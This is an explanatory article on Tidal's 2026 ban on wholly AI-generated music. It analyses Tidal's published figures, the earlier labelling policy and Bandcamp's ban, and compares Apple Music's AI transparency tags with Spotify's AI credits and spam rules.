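# Tidal's ban on fully AI-generated music

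## What Tidal announced, and how music reaches a streaming service

Tidal is a subscription music streaming service and a smaller rival of Spotify and Apple Music. On November 24, 2026, it announced that from December 9 it would stop carrying recordings made entirely with generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound from a written request. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal at its owner, the financial technology company Block, expects the ban to remove about 29 million tracks. (Some outlets spell his name Anderson.) Tidal will still allow music that people write, perform or produce with some help from AI.

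*Tidal Set to Ban AI Made Music from Platform* (Mahmud, 2026) lists Spotify, Deezer and Apple Music as services that have acted against AI-made music without banning it. Tidal was in that group until November, having labelled such tracks and paid no royalties on them since June 2026.

As of December 6, 2026, Tidal had not begun the removals, so the figure of 29 million deletions is a forecast and the completion date is only planned. No change to the rules or the timetable had been reported since the announcement.

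### The three rules

Tidal published the policy as a statement on X. The fullest account of it comes from Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, who sets out three rules:

1. Tidal will delete the tracks in its catalogue that it determines to be wholly AI-generated. It starts on December 9 and expects to finish by the beginning of 2027.
2. Distributors, the companies that deliver artists' recordings to streaming services, may no longer deliver such tracks to Tidal.
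3. Tidal will reject any submission whose metadata identifies it as the work of AI tools alone. Metadata is the information that travels with a track, such as its title, artist, credits and any statement that AI was used.

Rejection by metadata is the simplest of these to carry out, since a computer just reads a field in a form, but it catches only the people who fill in that field truthfully. Deletion reaches further. Breihan (2026) reports in *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* that Tidal will take down a wholly AI-generated track whether the distributor labelled it or Tidal's own tools detected it. Boles (2026) points out in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that the announcement did not explain how Tidal decides that a track is wholly AI-generated, though the trade press names a detector from the French company Ircam Amplify.

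The rules also cover Tidal Upload, which lets independent artists put music on the service for free without a distributor. Otherwise, anyone whose distributor rejected an AI-generated track could have uploaded it themselves. Uploaded tracks earn no streaming royalties. According to MusicRadar, Tidal instead offered $100 for each day a track spends on a featured playlist, and a contest with $100,000 for each of ten independent artists in the United States.

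The ban applies only to recordings, and only to those that are wholly AI-generated. Both limits come from the policy that Tidal adopted in June. In the version of its *AI Policy* that preceded the ban, Tidal said it acted only on wholly generated recordings because detection technology was weak and it wanted to avoid false positives (human-made tracks that a detector marks as AI-generated). It added that it would extend its actions to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improves. Houghton reports that the November rules keep the same limits for now. VICE (2026) described the ban as covering records made "primarily" with AI, which is wider than the rule.

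The June policy also let artists appeal through a support form if Tidal had wrongly tagged their track as AI-generated. Boles observes that none of the reports on the ban described an appeals process, so it is unclear whether artists can use the same form to restore a deleted recording. Mistakes are more serious under the ban because they remove the music altogether, rather than just withholding royalties and adding a misleading notice.

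### What the generators produce

Fully AI-generated recordings come from programs such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria. A user types a request, perhaps for a slow country song about a lost dog, and the program returns a finished audio file, so nobody has to sing, play or mix anything. The file has instruments and, if the user wants them, vocals and lyrics. The underlying model was trained on a very large number of existing recordings and builds new audio from the patterns in them.

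Musicians were using AI before Suno and Udio existed. In *Ai music is flooding streaming services but who wants it*, O'Brien cites Taryn Southern's *I AM AI* (2018) and Holly Herndon's *Proto* (2019), both made with substantial help from AI, and dates the change to the launch of Suno in December 2023 and of Udio in April 2024. Southern and Herndon each used AI to make one album, whereas a Suno user can make dozens of songs in an afternoon, with almost no extra effort for each one.

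Suno's users download these songs and send them to Tidal through the same channels that other musicians use. Suno does not place the songs there itself, although VICE's summary suggests that it does. This is why the ban puts duties on distributors but not on Suno.

A recording is also distinct from the composition it performs. The composition is the melody and the words, which anyone can record anew, and the recording is one fixed performance of them in sound. If two bands record the same song, there are two recordings and one composition, often with different owners, and a streaming service owes money for both the recordings and the composition. Tidal's policy doesn't cover compositions, so if a band records a song whose lyrics and tune were written by a chatbot, the track falls outside the ban.

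### From the uploader to the service

Musicians cannot upload directly to Deezer, Spotify or Apple Music. Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* explains that record companies and distributors upload music for the artists they have under contract, and that everyone else can use a "self-service" distributor. Tidal works the same way, except for Tidal Upload.

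The uploader opens an account with a distributor, usually for a modest fee, then submits the audio file and a cover image and fills in the metadata. The distributor converts these into the format that streaming services require and sends them to many services at once, which the industry calls a delivery. Each service then files the track under an artist's name and makes it available. When people play it, the service reports the streams and pays the distributor, which takes any share it charges and passes the rest to the uploader.

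Tidal usually has a contract only with the company that delivered a track, not with the person who made it, so it has to enforce any rule against uploaders through distributors. Uploaders may not have chosen Tidal specifically, because one form can send a song to every large service in the world. Services also sort music largely by the artist name in the metadata, so a track that a stranger uploads under a real singer's name may appear on that singer's page. Tidal calls this artist-name impersonation and removed tracks for it before the ban.

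### How a service divides the money

A streaming service does not normally pay a fixed price per play. It sets aside a share of its revenue, the royalty pool, and usually divides the pool among rightsholders in proportion to streams:

payment to a rightsholder = pool × (that rightsholder's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose the pool for a month is $1 million and listeners play 200 million streams. Each stream is worth half a cent. If somebody commits streaming fraud by using bots to add 2 million streams of generated tracks, the total rises to 202 million but the pool stays the same size. The bot owner collects about $9,900, and every other rightsholder's payment falls by about 1%, even if no listener ever hears the tracks.

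Under the formula, a track with no streams receives no payment, so it takes nothing from the royalty pool. Unplayed tracks can still do harm in other ways, such as by filling up search results or using storage and processing. Tidal's policy of June 29 had already ended royalties for the wholly AI-generated recordings it could identify, though they stayed available, as Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* reported at the time.

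### Who owns Tidal, and how large it is

Giella (2026) reports in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that the Scandinavian company Aspiro launched Tidal in 2010. A company owned by the rapper Jay-Z bought it in 2015 and presented it as the first artist-owned streaming service. Its shareholders included Beyoncé, Rihanna, Jack White and Alicia Keys. Block, then called Square, bought a majority stake in 2021 for nearly $300 million. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Block, runs the company.

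Tidal has marketed itself on its closeness to musicians and its sound quality, and it built its reputation on both, according to 404 Media's *Tidal Says It Won’t Pay Royalties for AI-Generated Music*. It is far smaller than Spotify, but it is hard to say by how much because none of the reports that Boles compared gave a subscriber number. The 29 million tracks therefore give a fair idea of how much music the ban will remove, but not of how many listeners it will affect.

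### Tidal's figures

Tidal and Andersen backed the announcement with an unusual amount of data, all from Tidal's own systems. The first two columns of the table below give the figures as Houghton and Boles report them. The last column is inferred from those figures by simple arithmetic.

| What Tidal counted | Tidal's figure | What follows by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deliveries over 90 days detected as wholly AI-generated | 43% | With the expected rejections, about 190,000 deliveries of all kinds a day |
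| The same share on November 6 | More than 60% | Perhaps twice the usual number of AI deliveries that day |
| Tracks tagged as wholly AI-generated | About 27 million, or 6.3% of the catalogue | A catalogue of about 430 million tracks |
| Tagged tracks attributed to Suno | 94% | About 25 million tracks |
| Tagged tracks with no streams in three months | 96% | About 1.1 million tagged tracks had at least one stream |
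| Tracks removed for suspected artist-name impersonation | More than 65,000 | One for every 415 tagged tracks |
| Expected rejections from December 9 | 80,000 to 85,000 a day | About 30 million a year |
| Expected deletions | About 29 million | About 2 million more than the tagged tracks |

Some of these numbers changed in press reports. VICE gave 60% as the share of all new songs, but it was the peak on a single day. Breihan reported 60,000 removals for impersonation, while VICE reported 66,000. The headline of The Irish Times' *Tidal bans AI-generated music, plans to delete 27m songs* (2026) used the number of tagged tracks instead of Andersen's forecast.

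Tidal's figures for daily deliveries are similar to those of Deezer, a French competitor. If 80,000 to 85,000 AI tracks a day make up 43% of what arrives, Tidal receives between 186,000 and 198,000 tracks a day. The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music* (2026) gives Deezer's estimate as about 75,000 AI tracks a day, roughly 44% of uploads, which implies about 170,000 deliveries in all. The two services should have similar numbers because they take deliveries from much the same distributors. The match is some evidence that Tidal has not inflated the problem, but weaker evidence that either company's detector is right about any particular track.

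The 90-day figure is a better guide to the scale of the influx than the November 6 peak, when wholly AI-generated tracks made up 60% of deliveries. Tidal usually receives about 110,000 other tracks a day. If it received that many on November 6, the 60% share means more than 160,000 AI tracks arrived, about double the daily average. But the share could also have jumped because other deliveries were unusually low that day, and the percentage alone doesn't show which happened.

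The tag is on 27 million tracks, but Andersen expects to delete 29 million. Boles noticed the gap and found no explanation in any report. New arrivals account for part of it. At 85,000 a day, the fifteen days between the announcement and December 9 add about 1.3 million tracks, for a total of 28.3 million. Tidal plans to reject such tracks on delivery after that date, so later deliveries should not increase the total.

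The remaining 700,000 could be due to rounding, since 27.4 million plus 1.3 million is 28.7 million, which someone might loosely call 29 million. Or Tidal may have counted the tagged tracks some days before it published the figure, or it may expect to find more generated tracks among its older music. The gap doesn't suggest that Tidal has quietly extended the rule to partly generated music. The explanation still matters to artists with borderline tracks, because a new search of the back catalogue would put currently untagged tracks at risk.

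If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of Tidal's catalogue, the whole catalogue holds about 430 million, yet in recent years Tidal has advertised more than 100 million songs. Recent growth cannot explain the difference, because adding 320 million tracks would take more than four and a half years even at today's rate of about 190,000 deliveries a day, and the rate used to be lower. More likely, the advertised figure counts songs and the percentage is based on a database of deliveries. Such a database may hold the same recording several times, as a single, on an album and on a compilation, and may list clean and explicit versions or different audio formats separately. This is a guess, as none of the coverage explains what Tidal's percentage is a percentage of.

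The tagged recordings amount to about a sixteenth of 430 million tracks. They would amount to about a quarter of 100 million songs, if few of them are duplicates. Neither proportion measures how often subscribers hear generated music, which depends on how often those tracks are streamed.

The only streaming figure Tidal published is that 96% of tagged tracks had no plays in three months. Andersen made a broader claim on X, that 96% of all AI-generated songs "receive zero plays at all", without the three-month limit. Houghton's article mistakenly describes the music as ignored by 96% of listeners, but the figure is a share of tracks, not listeners.

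Most of these tracks went unplayed, and only a small part of that is because they were new. At 80,000 to 85,000 a day, about 7.4 million of the 27 million tagged tracks arrived within the last 90 days, which leaves about 19.6 million older ones. Around 1.1 million tagged tracks had at least one play. Even if all of those were older tracks, at least 94% of the older tracks went unplayed.

Two other cautions matter more. First, Tidal's own rules held down plays during the three months it measured. It had been labelling generated tracks since the summer, and its June policy let listeners switch them off so that they would neither play nor appear in recommendations. Tidal had also stopped paying for these tracks, so there was little reason to run bots on them there. Second, the coverage includes no matching figure for music made by people. Much of that music also goes unheard on any large service,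 and without the comparison it is impossible to say how far generated tracks stand out.

People or bots played the other 4% of the 27 million tagged tracks, about 1.1 million, at least once in the three months that Tidal measured. Tidal has not said how many streams these tracks drew in total. If the total is tiny, subscribers will lose almost nothing to the ban. But if a few thousand of the tracks have real followings, some subscribers will soon lose music they chose to hear.

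The forecast of 80,000 to 85,000 rejections a day is also hard to reconcile with the ban on deliveries. If distributors obey the ban, most of these tracks will never reach Tidal, so it will have few to reject. The forecast matches the number that arrive now, so it is probably best read as an estimate of how many tracks will be kept off Tidal, whether distributors withhold them or Tidal rejects them. Boles suggests watching the 43% after December 9. A sharp fall would show that distributors had begun to filter. If it hardly changes, Tidal's detector will be doing nearly all the filtering.

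### In what sense Tidal is first

Andersen wrote that Tidal was the first "DSP" (digital service provider, the industry's term for a streaming service) to take this step, and he encouraged its peers to follow. Whether Tidal was first depends on which services count as DSPs.

Ten months earlier, in January 2026, Bandcamp banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI (CMS, *AI-Generated Music*, 2026), a stricter rule than Tidal's. But Bandcamp describes itself as an online record store and music community. It mainly sells music on behalf of artists and does not offer a monthly subscription to a catalogue of nearly everything. Landymore's *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs* (2026) excludes Bandcamp for these reasons and calls Tidal the only major streaming platform with a complete ban. VICE and Mahmud also list iHeartRadio, an American radio company's app,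 among the services that refused AI music earlier. A broadcaster chooses what it airs, so refusing a kind of music takes much less work than removing 29 million tracks from a catalogue.

Qobuz is a harder case because, like Tidal, it is a subscription service, and the two compete for listeners who care about sound quality. The Fader wrote in June 2026 that Qobuz prohibits content made 100% by AI. If that is right, Tidal came second. However, Giella's survey in November places Qobuz with Deezer among the services that label AI music and keep it out of recommendations. Most of the reporting therefore supports Andersen's claim if it is read narrowly. Tidal appears to be the first subscription streaming service to announce that it will delete every wholly AI-generated recording it carries and refuse new ones.

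## Why Tidal moved from labelling to a ban

Until November, Tidal's policy was to keep AI-generated music and label it. Tony Gervino (2026), Tidal's editor-in-chief, announced that policy on June 29 in an essay, *We're For Real*. He wrote that Tidal was "not here to bash technological advancement" and asked who Tidal was to tell artists that they couldn't experiment. The company announced the ban less than five months later.

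### The June policy

Tidal promised to put an "AI" badge next to every recording it detected as fully AI-generated. It would pay no royalties on those recordings, and independent artists could not sell them to fans through Tidal Upload. Tidal would also use automatic tools to remove AI-generated music that impersonated an artist or was used for fraud.

Music Business Worldwide quoted Tidal as saying that it "will accept AI-generated music" that met its standards and its agreements with rightsholders and distributors. Those standards gave Tidal broad discretion, since they also ruled out AI-generated music that "diminishes the quality of our service". Tidal told distributors to identify AI-generated music before delivering it and warned that it would begin to enforce this requirement.

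The policy also gave reasons for keeping the music. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, Tidal wrote that artists should have "the freedom to create with AI tools" and listeners "the autonomy to choose the type of content they consume". Tidal left open whether some generated music, such as music from models trained on properly licensed recordings, should earn royalties one day. The November rules, as Houghton sets them out, make no exception for licensed models.

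Sources disagree about when the royalties stopped. Music Business Worldwide dates the change to June 29, and the policy used the words "Starting today". But The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music* (2026) dates all the changes to July 15, as does Gervino. In an early version of its support page, Tidal also gave July 15 for both the labels and the loss of royalties. Tidal gave the clearest answer in an email to 404 Media, saying that royalties would be affected from July 15 and that detection tools would determine how it treated particular tracks from then on. So Tidal probably adopted the rule on June 29 but began withholding royalties on July 15, since it had to identify the tracks first.

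Tidal later let listeners turn off AI-labelled recordings in the app's settings. The early support page did not mention this option, but Tidal explained it in a version from after the labelling began. The recordings would no longer play and would drop out of the subscriber's personal recommendations, usually within a day, though album recommendations could take a few days. In the meantime, the app might still show such tracks, greyed out.

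The switch worked only on recordings that Tidal had labelled, so a generated track that the detector missed would play as before. Subscribers also had to find the setting and use it. For everyone else, labelled tracks could still play and appear in recommendations.

### What changed by November

In June, Gervino complained mainly about fraud. He wrote that Tidal's inboxes were "inundated" with fully generated music "impersonating existing artists purely for financial gain". Stopping the payments gives people who upload such music for money less reason to do so. He added that many subscribers had told Tidal they did not want to come across wholly AI-generated music, though he didn't say how many. The badge, and later the switch, let those subscribers avoid the music without taking it away from anyone else.

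By November the main complaint was volume. Parrish (2026), in *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music, Deleting 29 Million Songs From The App*, reproduces the post in which Andersen explained the decision. He wrote that Tidal had tagged and demonetised wholly AI-generated tracks, but they still made up 43% of deliveries in the previous 90 days, so "something more drastic needs to be done". In a statement quoted by Landymore, Tidal said that "at this scale", the artists subscribers want to find get buried.

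Boles describes a shift from a policy against fraud to one about the catalogue itself. But the ban was not a complete reversal, because Gervino had already called the June policy "a living document" and written that AI's takeover of the music industry was not inevitable if Tidal took "even greater steps now".

Impersonation remained one of Tidal's reasons. Tidal called it a "serious problem that has only increased in scale", according to Giella. But the July rules already prohibited it, and Tidal had removed more than 65,000 tracks on suspicion of it. That single total doesn't show whether the problem has grown. If all the removals came after July 15, they averaged about 500 a day, while Tidal was receiving more than 80,000 generated tracks a day. A blanket ban will catch some impersonations that Tidal's existing tools miss, which will help the artists concerned, but impersonation accounts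 for only a small part of the 29 million tracks Tidal plans to delete.

### The argument for deletion

Tidal did not set out its reasoning step by step, but its statements amount to this:

1. Wholly AI-generated tracks arrive in such numbers that they bury the work of human artists.
2. Labels and the loss of royalties have not slowed them enough.
3. Almost nobody plays these tracks.
4. Deleting them therefore costs listeners little and helps artists.

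Tidal released figures on how many generated tracks it receives and how few of them get played. It gave no evidence for its claims that these tracks make human artists harder to find and that deleting them will help artists.

To show that human artists are harder to find, Tidal would need evidence about what subscribers see. It could publish how often generated tracks appear in search results, or whether new artists reach fewer listeners than they did two years ago. The press reports on the ban contain only counts of tracks, and it isn't obvious which count matters. Generated tracks were 43% of recent deliveries, the relevant share for somebody browsing everything new, but only 6.3% of the catalogue, which is closer to the share somebody searching for an older song would encounter.

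Tidal's claim that AI impersonators divert streams and royalties from artists is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Few of the tagged tracks had any streams, and Tidal had stopped paying royalties on all of them. Landymore writes that the generated tracks would have reduced musicians' revenue if Tidal had not removed them, but the July policy had already prevented that wherever Tidal's detector worked. The claim about attention is more plausible, because a track that nobody plays can still push another down a list of results.

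Many human musicians also have tracks that nobody plays. Tidal anticipated this objection, conceding that "not all songs catch on immediately" and that artists need time to find an audience, but it said that the scale of AI uploads made the situation different. Scale is a reason to limit the total number of uploads, but it doesn't explain why one unplayed generated song does more harm than one unplayed song by a human musician. Tidal also needs a preference for human work to explain why it removes only the generated song. It stated one in June, when it said its priority was paying for "original works directly produced, written, and performed by people".

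### Whether the July measures failed

The best test of the effect of labels and lost royalties would be to compare uploads before and after July 15, when labelling started. The reports on the ban by Houghton, Giella, Boles, Landymore and Parrish give Tidal's figure for the 90 days beginning in late August, about six weeks later, but no figure from before labelling.

The Irish Times mentions a "huge increase" in AI-generated tracks on Tidal over several months but gives no numbers. Tidal would have gained more than 10 million of these tracks between July 15 and November 24 even if uploads had stayed constant at 80,000 a day.

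Deezer's figures can serve as a very rough substitute for the missing ones, since the two services share many distributors. Deezer estimated about 75,000 generated tracks a day in April, and Boles gives nearly 90,000 a day for June. Tidal's autumn figure of 80,000 to 85,000 falls between the two. If Tidal's intake in the spring was like Deezer's, it hardly changed after July. That would support Andersen's view that the measures did not work, but also mean that the problem had not become much worse since he and his colleagues chose labels over a ban. The two companies use different detectors, so small differences between their figures mean little.

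Andersen judged that the measures were not enough, which could be true even if they had cut uploads by half. If 43% is more than a music service should tolerate, he may not need to show that uploads held steady. Houghton makes the stronger claim that the measures failed to curb uploads, but the figures he reports can't establish that.

There was never much reason to expect a small service like Tidal to slow AI-generated uploads by itself. When Tidal stops paying, uploaders lose a small part of their possible income, and they save nothing by leaving Tidal out, since one form sends a song to all the large services. They also spend very little on each song. Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026), a guest essay by the communications founder Justin Ray, mentions one artist who uploaded 60,000 tracks that cost less than two cents each to generate. The whole batch would have cost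 under $1,200.

The July measures were therefore a poor test of demonetisation in general. If Spotify and Apple Music also refused to pay, uploaders would lose most of their potential income, and many might stop. The ban has the same limitation. It can keep generated tracks off Tidal, but it gives their makers little reason to produce fewer unless larger services accept Andersen's invitation to follow. Houghton expects distributors to add compulsory AI checks to their upload forms, which could widen the effect. But a distributor could instead leave Tidal out when it delivers a generated track.

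Ray's Hypebot essay defends the ban by criticising Spotify and Apple Music. Ray argues that both services let generated tracks draw on the same royalty pool as other music, and that labelling does nothing to change the incentive this creates. He concludes that the only solution is "removal from the catalog or exclusion from the royalty pool". This is an argument against labelling alone. Tidal's July policy had already excluded the tracks from the pool, so it was sufficient by Ray's standard, and he gives no separate reason for deleting them.

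### The option between a badge and deletion

A service can also keep generated tracks but stop recommending them to anyone, as Deezer and Qobuz do. Tidal's switch did this only for the subscribers who used it. Tidal could have turned AI-labelled recordings off by default and let subscribers turn them back on. That would have removed the tracks from the recommendations where they compete with human artists, and kept the June promise that listeners could choose. The reports on the ban do not explain why Tidal did not do this.

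Supporters of the ban can reasonably answer that recommendations are only one way people find music, and that Tidal would still have to store the hidden tracks and keep them out of search results and off artists' pages. The tracks get so few plays that most subscribers would never notice whether Tidal had hidden or deleted them.

But some generated acts have listeners. In June, 404 Media found two of them on Tidal, The Velvet Sundown and Breaking Rust, both with millions of plays on Spotify. The Velvet Sundown had just released a cover of Dolly Parton's "I Will Always Love You", with no AI label on either service. If Tidal judges such recordings to be wholly AI-generated, it will delete them along with millions of others that nobody has heard. Fans of these acts could have kept listening if Tidal had chosen to hide the recordings instead.

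The coverage of the ban doesn't include the number of subscribers who turned AI-labelled recordings off. If most did, Tidal could say that its listeners had already rejected the music. If hardly any did, they might not have minded it, or they might never have opened the settings.

### Bandcamp's ban

The nearest precedent is Bandcamp's ban, which the company announced on Reddit on January 13, 2026. The policy excludes music made wholly or substantially by AI and forbids using AI tools to impersonate "other artists or styles", according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). Including "styles" makes the impersonation rule much broader than Tidal's, because a song can imitate the sound of 1990s trip-hop without pretending to be by a particular artist.

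Bandcamp asked users to report music they suspected was AI-generated and reserved the right to remove tracks on suspicion alone. TechRadar welcomed Bandcamp's ban but doubted that user reports could enforce it, since most listeners cannot tell AI-generated music from human-made music. Tidal will instead rely on a detector and on distributors' declarations. Breihan describes Tidal as adopting "the Bandcamp approach", but the two services enforce their bans differently.

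The two companies also gave different kinds of reasons. Bandcamp said it wanted to protect its "vibrant community of real people making incredible music", and Giella quotes its promise to put "human creativity first". Neither reason depends on how many AI-generated tracks are uploaded or how many people play them.

Tidal's case depends on those numbers. If subscribers began to play generated music in large amounts, Tidal could no longer say that they lose little when it is deleted. It would need a reason more like Bandcamp's, that it wants to be a place for music by people. Landymore already reads the ban as a principled stand against the technology, in contrast to rivals that treat AI tracks as spam. Parrish reads Andersen's explanation as "essentially a housekeeping measure", which is closer to the reasons Andersen gave.

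Bandcamp also had an easier decision to make because, as TechRadar points out, it does not rely solely on streaming. When fans buy an album there, most of their money goes to its seller, so a generated album doesn't reduce other musicians' payments the way streams paid from a shared pool can. Bandcamp didn't need a ban to protect those payments, which suggests that it acted because it cared about the character of the site.

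### What Tidal gains by going first

Several writers attribute the ban to Tidal's commercial position. Boles argues that Tidal loses little by it, because deleting tracks that nobody plays barely affects subscribers and Tidal no longer has to store, index and recommend them. The decision would be much harder for a service on which generated tracks earned real streams. Houghton thinks Tidal is betting that human-only music will set it apart from its competitors.

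Tidal's customers seem more likely than most listeners to pay for a promise about who made the music. 404 Media describes them as people who care about audio formats and keep a $200 digital-to-analogue converter beside the computer, and says that Tidal built its reputation partly on giving artists a bigger share of the money. The ban also required little new work. Tidal had been tagging generated tracks since July, so by November it had a list of about 27 million to delete.

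By November, labelling AI music was no longer enough to make a streaming service stand out. Deezer was doing it before Tidal, Qobuz had announced its own tags in February, and Apple Music was moving to a visible "Made With AI" label in the same week that Tidal announced the ban.

Tidal's wish to be known as the artists' service explains the ban better than saving money on storage, which cannot be the whole reason. A company that only wanted to cut costs would delete unplayed tracks whoever had made them, and would keep the roughly 1.1 million tagged tracks that somebody did play. Tidal instead plans to keep unplayed tracks made by people and remove tagged tracks even if they were played. Wanting to be known as the artists' service is also compatible with Tidal's own account, because a company that sells itself on loyalty to musicians can profit from doing what many musicians want.

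The timing also fits both explanations. Tidal had the same brand in June, when it chose to accept AI-generated music. By November it had four months of results from its detector and knew how little people played this music, so Andersen and his colleagues may have changed their minds. They may also have noticed that their rivals had caught up on labelling. The reports don't give enough evidence to separate these motives.

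Tidal's next decisions may reveal more about its priorities, especially those that cost money and attract little publicity. Boles wanted Tidal to publish an appeals process before December 9 for artists whose work it deletes by mistake. A musician who had lost an album would depend on that process, but Tidal would need staff to run it and few subscribers would know it existed.

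## How Apple Music and Spotify keep AI-generated music and inform listeners

Andersen invited other streaming services to follow Tidal, but neither Apple Music nor Spotify appears to have responded publicly. Both still accept fully AI-generated recordings, and both spent much of 2026 deciding what to tell listeners about them. Apple wants record companies and distributors to disclose where AI did a sizeable part of the work, so that it can tell listeners. Spotify leaves disclosure to the artist and focuses on spam, impersonation and made-up artists.

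### Apple's four tags

Apple introduced its "Transparency Tags" on March 4, 2026, in a newsletter to the music industry. A tag is an entry in the metadata that a record company or distributor delivers with a release. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* lists four, each for a different part of the release:

- The artwork tag applies to a whole album and covers still or moving cover art.
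- The track tag applies to a single sound recording.
- The composition tag applies to the song that the recording performs.
- The music video tag applies to the video.

Apple says suppliers should add a tag when AI generated a "material portion" of the part the tag describes. This covers much more than Tidal's ban. For instance, if a band records a song written by a chatbot, Tidal's ban doesn't apply, but the record company should use Apple's composition tag.

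In March the tags were available but optional, and Apple said it would later require them for new deliveries. Until then, Apple would assume that an untagged work involved no AI, according to Weatherbed in The Verge. A missing tag could therefore mean that people had made everything, that the distributor had not yet updated its forms, or that someone had chosen not to disclose the use of AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, said it was unresolved what would happen when suppliers chose not to declare AI.

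In the newsletter, quoted in Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content*, Apple called proper tagging "the first step in giving the music industry the data and tools" to work out its response to AI.

### The August email

On August 20, 2026, Apple told its suppliers by email that the tags would become compulsory. Stereogum's *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) quotes the new rule, which applies "where AI was used to create a material portion of the content". The rule expressly includes tracks that Apple calls AI-platform-generated, meaning "anything that is primarily derived from a generative AI service". An unedited Suno song fits that definition. A Suno song with one real guitar added probably does too, though Tidal's current ban would not cover it.

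Apple did not define "material portion" in the passages that the press quoted. A fully generated lead vocal surely counts. It is less clear whether a generated tambourine does, and distributors could reasonably disagree.

In the email, Apple also promised that listeners would see the tags "later this year" as "Made With AI" labels (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). Apple gave no exact date and has until the end of December to meet its timetable. As of December 6, there seem to be no reports of the label appearing in the app, so it is safest to treat it as announced but not launched.

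*Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that the visible label will appear on tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. If Apple uses the same wording for all four, a string quartet's album could be labeled "Made With AI" because the record company generated its cover with AI. Apple could prevent this by showing listeners which of the four tags the supplier had used, but as of August it had not published the label's design.

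### Checks, penalties and royalties at Apple

Apple said it relies on suppliers because they are "best positioned to know how their content was created". That is true of a record company that arranged and paid for the recording sessions, but less so of a self-service distributor, which usually knows only what the uploader entered in its form.

Suppliers now have a duty to declare, but the reports on the August email describe no procedure for checking declarations and no penalty for leaving out a tag.

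Apple may be able to check more than it has promised to. Alston notes that, according to Apple, wholly AI-generated music makes up more than a third of monthly uploads. Apple disclosed that figure while the tags were still optional, so it is unlikely to have come from the tags alone. Apple probably has some way of detecting generated music itself. It could compare its detection results with the tags and question any distributor whose declarations fell far short, without showing listeners the results for particular songs. Apple has not announced any such plan.

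The reports on the email do not mention royalties either, so tagged tracks presumably earn money on the same terms as other tracks, as Ray complained in Hypebot.

Apple's tags record whether AI made part of a release, not which recordings the AI model learned from. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) describes a stricter policy, in which Apple and Amazon demand "legal proof of training-data consent" before they accept a track. Apple's statements quoted in the press do not support this. Such a rule would exclude the output of every generator trained on music without permission, and Apple would have little need to label music it had already refused.

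### Why Apple might prefer a label to a ban

Apple has not published an argument against banning AI-generated music, but its policy suggests a fairly strong one, which is that labels can cover far more music than a ban can. Few people would want a service to delete every album with generated cover art or a generated string part, but many listeners might like to know which albums have them. Tidal must be confident that a recording is wholly AI-generated before it acts, while Apple can ask for a declaration about anything from the artwork to the vocals because it only displays the answer.

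Mistakes are also easier to fix. If a supplier accidentally tags a human recording as AI-generated, the artist can ask the supplier to correct the metadata, and the music stays available in the meantime, unlike a recording that Tidal has deleted.

Apple also has little commercial reason to hurry. It says generated music makes up less than 0.5% of listening, despite its large share of uploads. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, writes that the platforms are betting that listening may not stay this low. If people start playing much more generated music, Apple will already have a way to identify it and won't have to reverse a ban that has become unpopular with subscribers.

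This argument depends on suppliers telling the truth. Once some songs carry a "Made With AI" label, listeners may assume that people made all the others, so an undeclared AI-generated track could seem more trustworthy than before. Labels also don't reduce the number of generated tracks, which was Andersen's main complaint.

### Spotify's rules on impersonation and spam

Spotify is the largest music subscription service, reporting 761 million users and 293 million paying subscribers in 2026. Its rules therefore matter much more than Tidal's to anyone who uploads generated music for money.

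Spotify set out its approach in September 2025, starting with a stricter rule on impersonation. A track may imitate an artist's voice, through AI cloning or any other method, only if that artist has authorised it. Spotify also promised to act on artist-name impersonation. It was testing ways for distributors to stop these releases, and it would let artists report a misplaced release before it came out.

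The second part was a spam filter for tactics including mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to rank higher in search results and artificially short tracks, which fit more streams into an hour of listening. The filter would identify uploaders and tracks using these tactics, tag them and stop recommending them. Spotify said it would introduce the filter cautiously to avoid penalising the wrong people.

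Neither rule depends on whether the music was made with AI. Under Spotify's definition, a person who records rain and uploads it a thousand times under different titles is a spammer, even if the recording is real, while someone who generates one song and releases it honestly is not. Spotify said that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it".

Spotify's explanation centers on money. Its annual payments for music grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and it argued that large payouts attract people who want to exploit the system. In its plans for 2026, Spotify again described low-quality AI music as a way for "bad actors" to divert royalties. Tidal took much the same view in June, but it also treats volume as a problem in itself, which Spotify has not done.

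### AI credits

The third part of Spotify's September announcement was a plan to show listeners where AI had contributed to a song, using a metadata standard that the industry was developing. Spotify objected to sorting every song into AI or not AI because it saw the use of AI tools as "a spectrum, not a binary".

Spotify began testing AI credits on April 16, 2026, with the distributor DistroKid as its first partner, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026). The credits appear beside those for songwriters and producers. An artist can use them to disclose that AI supplied the lyrics, the vocals, an instrument or the production. Spotify's guidance for distributors limits the credits to roles that AI performed entirely, so a singer who used AI to clean up her own vocal would not need one.

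Listeners can easily miss this information. During the test, Spotify shows AI credits only on mobile phones, in the song credits and on the now-playing screen. They do not appear on artists' profiles or as a label on the track itself. Even if the uploader of a song generated entirely by Suno credited AI with every role, a listener would still have to open the credits and work out that nobody had sung or played anything.

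The uploader could also leave the credits blank. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* stresses that the AI tags appear only when an artist chooses to add them. Spotify has tried to encourage disclosure by promising not to demote tracks because of what their makers disclose, but makers face no penalty for dishonesty either.

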